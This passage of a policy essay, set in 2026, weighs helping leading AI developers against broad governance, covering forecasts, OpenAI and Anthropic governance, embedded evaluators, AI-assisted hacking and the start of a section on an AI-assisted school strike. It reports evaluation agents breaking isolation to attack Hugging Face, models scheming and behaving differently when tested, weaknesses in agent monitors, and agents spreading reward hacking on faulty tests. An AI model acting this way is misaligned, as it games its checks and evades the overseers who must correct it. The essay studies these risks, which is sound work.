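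METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Anthropic has a separate threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires AI to have roughly doubled the pace of progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra thought the company had probably crossed this second threshold. She calculated that if the acceleration compounded, a naive extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year. Researchers estimating r disagree about whether it will compound.

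### Forecasts of superintelligence

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. In November, he predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics was a major reason. In 2024, AI could barely solve high-school competition problems, and in 2026 it solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours.

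Toby Ord has pointed out that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful new questions or founding new fields of mathematics. Patel answered that AI companies don't need much new theory. He said they need someone to try large numbers of well-defined ideas and combine results from neighbouring fields, which is what current AI does best. This is a good reply, but a computer can check a proof with little computation, while testing a new training method at full scale may require thousands of chips. Faster progress in mathematics therefore does not settle whether limited computing power would slow AI research.

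Some people who use AI every day at work see much less of a change. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) addresses one such reader's complaint first. Patel agreed that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. His forecast depends on either AI research needing those abilities less than most jobs do or automated researchers finding a way to supply them.

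Other forecasters disagree, but less than one might expect. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports a debate between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Kokotajlo put the chance of such an explosion by then above 50 percent and expected superintelligence in 2027. Both thought society needed a serious plan either way.

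The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a 1 in 3 chance that, without any slowdown, superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government would exist within a year, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

These forecasts concern different events, so averaging them would be misleading. But even a sceptic such as Erdil assigns a substantial chance to superintelligence before 2029. Arrival dates are only part of the evidence on the first premise, because superintelligence could arrive in 2028 and be well aligned, or people could gradually lose control to less capable systems. The evidence indicates that the first superintelligent systems are a major source of existential risk, but it doesn't show that they account for nearly all of it.

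### How few developers are at the frontier

The second premise is easier to test. In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made the strongest public models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. About a week later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

Computing power is more widely spread, but these companies still take a large share. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI and Anthropic would get about a third of the computing power coming online in 2026. Other companies often build the data centres and rent them out, so someone trying to influence frontier AI development could also approach the data centres' owners.

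Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, trail the leaders. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that the best of these models, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) had estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so open-weight models are probably further behind the best models in existence.

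A few groups therefore lead the field, with several others close behind. How much their lead matters depends on what a company could do with an advantage of a few months.

### When a lead of a few months would be decisive

The advantage from a lead of a few months can grow or shrink as the pace of progress changes. If a follower copies the leader's path exactly, three months behind, and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, the leader's software is initially about 1.4 times as efficient as the follower's. After the leader has completed ten doublings, that ratio is about 1.07 if r is 0.8, about 2.6 if r is 1.2, and more than 60 if r is 2.52.

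Even a sixtyfold advantage in software would not be decisive unless the leader turned it into power over its rivals before they caught up, stole its model or sabotaged its data centres. That power might come from finding weaknesses in every important computer network, which software could do quickly, or from producing a new weapon, which would require factories. Barnett and Scher list similar obstacles for a US national project, which would have to keep its lead, avoid war and convert better AI into an advantage over other countries. They think some of these steps look very difficult.

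To take over, a misaligned AI would need to overpower people and any other AI systems they used to defend themselves. Its developer's lead would matter only if those systems were too weak to stop it. If several companies trained their models by similar methods, the defending systems might also be unreliable. Making only the leading company safer would then not be enough, because the other builders would have the same problem.

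### Could anyone have named the builders in advance?

People who adopt the developer-focused strategy must choose whom to help before superintelligence exists. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, the year Google bought DeepMind. OpenAI started in 2015, and some of its former staff founded Anthropic in 2021. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the most important Chinese developers of open-weight models, both began in 2023.

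In 2020, when Dafoe recommended helping the most likely builders, a well-informed donor would probably have named DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the three companies that led the field six years later. The donor would have had no way to name DeepSeek or Moonshot, and would have missed Anthropic, which did not yet exist. But Anthropic's founders were then working at OpenAI. Help that changed how they thought about safety could have gone with them to the new company, while a special board or a contract with OpenAI would not have.

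The second premise is therefore much stronger over three years than over fifteen. If superintelligence arrives by 2030, as Patel expects, today's leaders are good candidates to build it, because a new competitor would have little time to raise money, hire researchers and obtain chips. Erdil's median forecast is 2040, 14 years from now, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed 14 years ago, in 2012. A developer-focused strategy based on Patel's forecast would involve working closely with particular companies, while for Erdil's it makes more sense to train people and develop safety methods that any future builder could use.

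Even a correct list of companies might not identify the people in charge. Barnett and Scher expect governments to get more involved as AI becomes important to their armies and economies. If a government merged several companies into one project, the staff and computing power might stay the same while military officers and government officials took over the decisions.

### Many agents inside one company

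An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to classify an AI risk. During a cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

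In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described the agents as behaving like a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets unrelated to its task. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but he said less serious incidents had also occurred at Anthropic and elsewhere in the industry. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take control of computers across the internet, and he called for developers to improve their models more slowly.

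The incident fits the ecology perspective in that no single agent dominated. Each agent was far less capable than a superintelligence, and much of the danger came from how they worked together, so testing one agent alone might not have revealed it. Yet a single company had built the agents, set up the evaluation and controlled the computers they ran on. Its staff had the best chance to notice the behaviour and stop it, as the second premise would suggest. Even in a world of many agents, there may still be good reason to focus on a few companies, as with services that run on a few foundation models.

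That reason weakens as these abilities spread. If open-weight models trail the leading models by three to seven months, people outside the leading companies will soon be able to run large groups of comparably capable agents on their own computers. OpenAI could improve its supervision after July but would have no control over those agents. Hugging Face and other possible targets would need their own defences, whether or not the leading companies became safer.

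## Whether outsiders can make leading developers safer

The case for helping the likely builders of superintelligence also depends on whether outsiders can make those builders safer without adding more risk than they remove. People have tried to do this in four ways. Donors have funded a developer in return for a role in its governance. Researchers who feared AI have founded a careful developer of their own or joined an existing one. Outside evaluators have tested companies' models and checked their claims. Other researchers have invented safety methods and hoped developers would adopt them.

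Money and talented staff can speed up AI development as well as make it safer. Evaluation is less likely to speed it up, but evaluators who need a company's permission to do their work may reassure the public without good grounds.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than two years old. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy received no equity.

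Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It wanted to work closely with one of the few industry groups that were explicitly pursuing transformative AI, advancing the state of the art and employing top researchers. It thought that OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best, and that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research and analysis of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy was therefore following the developer-focused strategy three years before Dafoe described it.

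Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Although such personal ties make it easier to advise a grantee, they also make it harder to judge the grantee impartially.

*An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017) disputed the view that $30 million was cheap for a board seat, given that OpenAI's backers had pledged about $1 billion. Hoffman argued that if the money hardly mattered to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else from Open Philanthropy, most obviously an endorsement. Hoffman feared that people looking for ways to help with AI safety would treat the grant as a sign of expert consensus. If the money did matter, Open Philanthropy was enlarging an organisation that Hoffman believed was making AI more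 dangerous.

Readers objected that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, so it had little need for an endorsement. They also pointed out, correctly, that OpenAI might not receive all the money it had been pledged. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The grant was therefore roughly a fifth of its donations, rather than the 3 percent calculated from pledges. The larger share weakens Hoffman's argument about endorsement but makes the worry about enlarging OpenAI more serious.

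### Why the effect of the grant is hard to establish

Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without the $30 million grant. Defenders later argued that OpenAI would certainly have existed, and would either have raised money from investors sooner or received more from its original backers. Sceptics replied that success in AI research is partly a matter of chance, and more money allows more attempts. Suppose each attempt costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of producing a result impressive enough to attract large investors. If OpenAI would otherwise have had $100 million, the grant raises its chance of at least one such result from 63 to 73 percent. If it could have drawn on the full $1 billion, the grant makes almost no difference to that chance.

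Karnofsky's influence is even harder to measure. He encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but some of them already cared about both, and outsiders cannot see into board meetings. He later told Dwarkesh Patel that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but he thought OpenAI had also set important precedents and did not accept that it had been bad for the world overall.

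The people who went to work at OpenAI may have mattered more than the grant money. One supporter of the grant, who thought it was probably Open Philanthropy's best, guessed that staff who shared Open Philanthropy's concerns had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. The supporter also thought most of them would have worked there without the grant. If so, the grant deserves less of the blame for that speedup and less of the credit for any safety work they did.

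Open Philanthropy planned to judge its partnership with OpenAI by whether it had changed what OpenAI did, whether OpenAI was still a leading group, and whether the two organisations still agreed on the main risks. OpenAI remained a leader, so Open Philanthropy had chosen an important organisation. It is still unclear whether the partnership changed OpenAI for the better.

### OpenAI's board after the grant

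In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company that capped investors' returns and answered to the nonprofit's board. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined the board that year.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors, including Toner, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and said he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

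OpenAI's directors had the legal power to remove the chief executive, but they could not run the company without its staff, whom Microsoft was ready to hire. Many employees held equity that would have lost much of its value if the company had collapsed. The directors weakened their position by explaining very little in public, so a better-prepared board might have done better. Still, a donor who obtains a board seat should not expect to control a company whose employees and investors want something else.

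OpenAI restructured again in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took a stake of about 26 percent in a new public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft held about 27 percent. The foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and its own board has a Safety and Security Committee. The board also had substantial formal powers in 2023, so these powers may not give the foundation control in practice.

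### Anthropic and the race to the top

The former OpenAI staff who founded Anthropic tried to influence the industry by competing in it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of disaster depends heavily on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. A careful company could therefore reduce the risk from its competitors' models as well as its own.

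Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies can copy the safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices attract talented researchers, which gives competitors a reason to adopt the same practices, and detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the whole industry. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He adds that the term does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

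Recent events give his theory some support. In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. But both promises followed OpenAI's July incident, which had alarmed the public and the industry, so Anthropic's example was not the only pressure on Altman. The programme that OpenAI announced in November also gave evaluators much less access than he had promised, which suggests that a competitor may promise to match a safety practice without fully adopting it.

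Amodei admits a "real tension" in the strategy. A leading company has more influence over its competitors, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says that Anthropic has made many mistakes, that it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that its track record supports the strategy overall. But he is judging his own company, and it is plainly still racing. Anthropic released its record-setting Claude Fable 5.2 in the same month as the essay.

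Critics can accept that Anthropic is more careful than its competitors and still think the world would be safer without it. Another strong competitor gives the others a reason to hurry. Anthropic's good reputation may also attract researchers who would otherwise have refused to build frontier AI, a complaint Hoffman made about OpenAI in 2017. MIRI objects more fundamentally that if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, a careful developer that builds one causes the same disaster as a careless one.

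Amodei answers that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He believes developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Critics would find that promise more reassuring if someone outside the company could decide when the condition had been met, because Anthropic's leaders would have to make the judgment at a time when stopping could ruin their business.

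Anthropic's ownership structure is meant to protect such decisions from investors. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026) described the company's filing to sell shares to the public. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic's stock, elects a majority of the board. Through a holding company, the seven co-founders own a single special share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. They lose this control if the number of co-founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days. Public shareholders have almost no control, so they could not easily force Anthropic to release a model its leaders thought unsafe.

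The structure offers less protection against the founders' own mistakes, because it concentrates so much power in their hands. The company also still needs revenue, and customers can leave and researchers can resign whatever voting rights the shareholders have. In 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, then agreed to his return within days after most employees threatened to quit.

### Safety research that developers adopt

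Researchers can influence developers without owning or governing them, by inventing methods that developers want to use. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano and Amodei, showed how to train an AI system by asking people which of two of its attempts at a task they preferred. Leading developers later used this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to make language models follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests.

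The method also made the models much easier to sell. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, whose success after its release in late 2022 brought far more money and competition into AI. Developers adopt a safety method most readily when it also improves their products, so the methods that spread most easily may do the most to speed up AI. This is an example of the problem Nielsen feared in well-meant alignment work.

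Research that looks for faults has less commercial value. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, has worked with OpenAI on several such projects. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts that they tested training meant to prevent scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. They also found that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated. As reinforcement learning continued, models could increasingly favour what the grader would reward over what the user had asked for.

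Developers can fix some faults without giving up much. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the working system, though METR has not verified this. At Anthropic, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking similar monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A company has good commercial reasons to repair its security, but it has less reason to act on evidence that its most profitable training method makes models deceptive, and outsiders cannot force it to act.

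### From testing models to working inside companies

Outside testing began as a check on nearly finished products. OpenAI has let independent groups test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4, and the groups testing GPT-5 examined dangers such as deception and offensive hacking. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this was not enough. A company may use a misaligned model internally long before releasing it, and the model could interfere with its successor's training. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model that recognises a test may also behave well only during the test.

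An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who has access similar to an employee's inside an AI company. Amodei compared the role to that of supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic (2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a team from METR this kind of access. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

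In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI listed the four organisations it chose as assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies their internal workings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe what the assessors can see and publish.

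| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access similar to employees' | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Models and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a further assessment of its monitoring planned | Subject to OpenAI's rules on confidentiality and disclosure periods |
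| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally | Nothing about internal-only models; the foundation's safety committee receives the full findings |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some public findings |

Evaluators may also have to wait before publishing. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI wanted time to fix any problems before evaluators published them. Waiting is sensible for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but harder to justify for evidence that a model is already dangerous to its users.

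Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will report what OpenAI refused. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought that the arrangements fell well short of Altman's promise and that Goodfire's role looked much like contract work for OpenAI.

In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. It also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask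 to speak to more people, that it expects to deepen its relationships with them, and that the industry has no agreed standards yet.

By early December, OpenAI and Apollo were arguing in public. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI had limited the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Nightingale's researchers warned in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. Apollo's freedom to complain is valuable because the public now knows how little a reassuring report might cover, but complaining cannot make OpenAI widen the assessment.

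### What evaluators have achieved

METR's reviews at Anthropic have already changed what outsiders know. In May 2026 METR (2026) judged that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had accelerated its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Without an evaluator who could read both versions, the public would not have known how close the estimate was to two.

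METR's later assessment of research acceleration showed the limits of such access. METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made heavy redactions. According to METR, Anthropic said it made them to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. When a committee of British MPs asked for the missing material, Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026) accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off. Anthropic's stated reason may well be sincere, since publishing the details of a faster research method could make the race worse. But the secrecy also protects its commercial advantage, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

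Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable, but Anthropic stopped the check before METR had reached a conclusion. The result would have been some of the most useful evidence about whether the company puts its resources where its public statements suggest.

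### How independent the evaluators are

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that it is not. METR shares a research centre with some AI company employees, and some of its staff have close social ties to people at those companies. Gyges argued that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. METR also has few staff, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has.

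METR does not take payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of the company's models for its assessment of research acceleration. During that work, one team member received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and METR had a colleague with no such conflict of interest review that person's work. These precautions help, and METR's criticism of Anthropic's reports is better evidence of independence than any policy. But Bot Mutiny notes that METR has warned that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

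The shortage of staff is just as serious. METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees on the 11-week assessment, or roughly half a year of one person's work. A team of that size can examine a few important claims but cannot watch a whole company. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each said they expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to evaluate AI. The money could solve the staffing problem but make evaluation less independent, since Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI. Anthropic acknowledges there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

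The comparison with banking supervisors therefore overstates the power of AI evaluators. A supervisor's authority comes from the state, so a bank that dislikes the findings cannot dismiss the supervisor. An AI evaluator's main power is to tell the public what it found, or at least what it could not examine. That can embarrass a company that cares about its reputation, but it might not stop one that believes it is about to win a race.

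### Scorecards

Some outsiders compare AI companies' safety practices. The best-known comparison is the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments. In the July 2025 index, independent experts gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. In the December 2025 index, Anthropic kept its C+, while OpenAI rose to a C+ and Google DeepMind to a C. No company scored above a D for existential safety in either edition.

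The grades depend partly on what companies disclose. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among those that had tested its o3 model. Such answers are better evidence of who did the testing than of what would have happened if the tests had found a serious danger. The index is useful for comparing companies and drawing attention to missing safeguards, but a C+ does not correspond to any particular chance of catastrophe. Both editions predate the embedded evaluators and the research acceleration of 2026.

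METR examined the danger more directly in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, so it could assess the risk from misaligned agents inside the companies. Such evidence is more informative than a letter grade, but it becomes outdated quickly. The July incident happened only four months after the assessment ended.

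### How much acceleration would cancel the benefit

A simple calculation shows what the acceleration objection requires. Suppose each extra year of preparation before superintelligence would reduce the risk of catastrophe by a fraction d, and help for a developer brings superintelligence forward by t years. To leave the total risk unchanged, the help must make the developers safer by enough to reduce the risk by

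1 − (1 − d)^t.

| Value of an extra year | AI arrives one month sooner | Six months sooner | Three years sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduces risk by 2% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| Reduces risk by 10% | 0.9% | 5.1% | 27.1% |

Even a modest improvement in safety could justify a grant that brought superintelligence forward by a month. A new frontier company that brought it forward by three years might have to reduce the risk by more than a quarter to be justified. Nobody has measured the acceleration or the improvement well enough to say whether supporting OpenAI early or founding Anthropic was justified.

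The value of an extra year also changes over time. In September, Amodei argued that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous agents. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, acceleration in OpenAI's early years did less harm to alignment research than the same acceleration would do today. But governments and other institutions could have used the lost time to prepare, even though the models were weak. Someone who expects most protection to come from outside the AI companies should therefore consider the early acceleration more harmful.

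This difference favours evaluation and research on monitoring over founding another frontier company. Evaluators may even slow a developer slightly, since its staff have to answer their questions and fix what they find. Outside help with monitoring probably adds little speed, because existing companies will build powerful models with or without it. The third premise is true in a limited sense: outsiders have already found faults and corrected public claims, but they have not shown that they can force a leading company to give up a large advantage.

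Outsiders can also only help developers that give them access. The embedded programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI do not cover open-weight developers such as Moonshot. Once a company has released a model's weights, evaluators embedded there cannot monitor how others use them.

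## The argument for broad governance

Anyone can run an open-weight model without its developer's help or knowledge. People who favour the broad governance strategy expect much of the danger from AI to arise in this way, among many users and in places that no AI company controls. Their argument has three premises:

1. Serious harm can arise where no single developer could have prevented it.
2. Existing institutions strongly affect how bad the harm becomes.
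3. Capacity that people build now will help in many different scenarios.

None of these premises requires superintelligence to be impossible or far away. But serious harm can fall far short of existential catastrophe, so the first premise matters for existential risk only if lesser harms add up to one, as in gradual disempowerment, or make a later catastrophe more likely.

Competition is one reason why a careful developer may be unable to prevent harm. If one company holds back a dangerous system and its rivals do not, the public gains little. In the Future of Humanity Institute version of his essay, Dafoe described "value erosion", in which competitors sacrifice things they care about, such as safety or privacy, to avoid falling behind. A reader objected that competition often makes products safer, because buyers will pay extra for a safe car, and that it makes them less safe mainly when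 someone other than the buyer would suffer. Dafoe replied that in a close enough race people will accept more danger even to themselves. They agreed that competition could make AI less safe, since an accident could hurt people who never bought the product.

Three cases from 2026 test the first two premises. Developers could have prevented some of the harm in each case, but the amount varies widely.

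### Hacking with cheap models

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the government agency that helps organisations defend their computers. In the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November, three officials described a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, the attackers combine software that security professionals designed for testing defences with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to AI models.

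The attackers need little skill. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, in which the attacker chose the target and simply asked the model to find a way in. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. Loui said that the safeguards on older open-weight models are easy to overcome, and that an attacker whose request fails can start a new session and try again.

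Developers could have stopped some of these attacks. A company that sells access to its models can look for illegal resellers and cut them off, and the developers of the open-weight models could have kept the weights private. But nobody can now recall the copies, and an attacker who loses one tool can pick up another. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) lists six attack frameworks that the NCSC named, and the agency expects such tools to come and go. The first premise, which concerns a single developer, therefore holds here. But if every developer of a capable model had kept its weights private, the rise in attacks would probably have come later.

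The evidence for the second premise is even stronger. The attackers exploited only known weaknesses, and the officials thought good security practice would have prevented nearly everything they had seen. The attacks are also noisy, so an organisation that monitors its network has a good chance of noticing them, at least until someone writes stealthier software.

Repeated attacks that take little effort can do a lot of damage without any new technique. Suppose each attempt on an organisation has a 2 percent chance of success. Ten independent attempts have about an 18 percent chance (1 − 0.98^10) of succeeding at least once, and a hundred have about an 87 percent chance. To bring the risk from a hundred attempts back down to 18 percent, the organisation would have to cut the chance per attempt to about 0.2 percent. In practice the attempts are not independent, because fixing a vulnerability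 defeats every attack that relies on it. This is why basic maintenance achieves so much and old, unmaintained systems are so dangerous.

This reassuring picture may not last. On 1 December the NCSC published a further warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no deliberately planted flaws. Good practice protects an organisation against known weaknesses, but less so against attackers who can discover new ones.

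### Cheating that spreads between agents

The second case is experimental, so it gives much better evidence about causes. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether AI agents learn reward hacking from one another. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting each working session as an agent.

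Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The agent was told not to tailor its code to the tests, and to stop and explain if it could not finish the task. An agent cheated if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test, for instance by returning the wrong answer the test expected. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which usually showed whether an automatic check had accepted each piece.

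| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
| A team record with a cheat that the check had accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| In a network of 256 agents, no neighbour who cheated | 2% |
| In a network of 256 agents, at least one neighbour who cheated | 44% |

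Teams could also start cheating without an example to copy. In one experiment, a third of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the check would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone who read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record but did not read the sentence.

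The experiments have limits. About four-fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Cheating also carried over only weakly to new problems. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, against 32 percent of those that had not. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. In the large networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. The agents seem to have picked up a method, and a sense that cheating was allowed, from what they could see at the time rather than developing a lasting disposition to cheat.

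A developer could perhaps have prevented nearly all of the cheating. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This weakens the experiment's support for the first premise, because better training by one company might have solved the problem. But Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another. A developer that tested the main model only by itself would have seen a cheating rate of 7 percent and might have considered the model fairly safe.

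The organisation running the agents controls other causes, such as what the shared record contains and which tests the agents can see. After an honest agent posted a warning about a cheat, 20 percent of its teammates still cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, compared with 82 percent if the record had already marked it as accepted. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when the record also showed that auditors had later overturned the decision to accept the cheat. Vaid recommends that organisations accept work only after it passes hidden tests. These results support the second premise on a small scale, since the same model behaved very differently under different workplace rules.

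### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a United Nations mission that counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the American strike was a war crime. It also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven, Palantir's battlefield intelligence platform, had recommended the site as a target.

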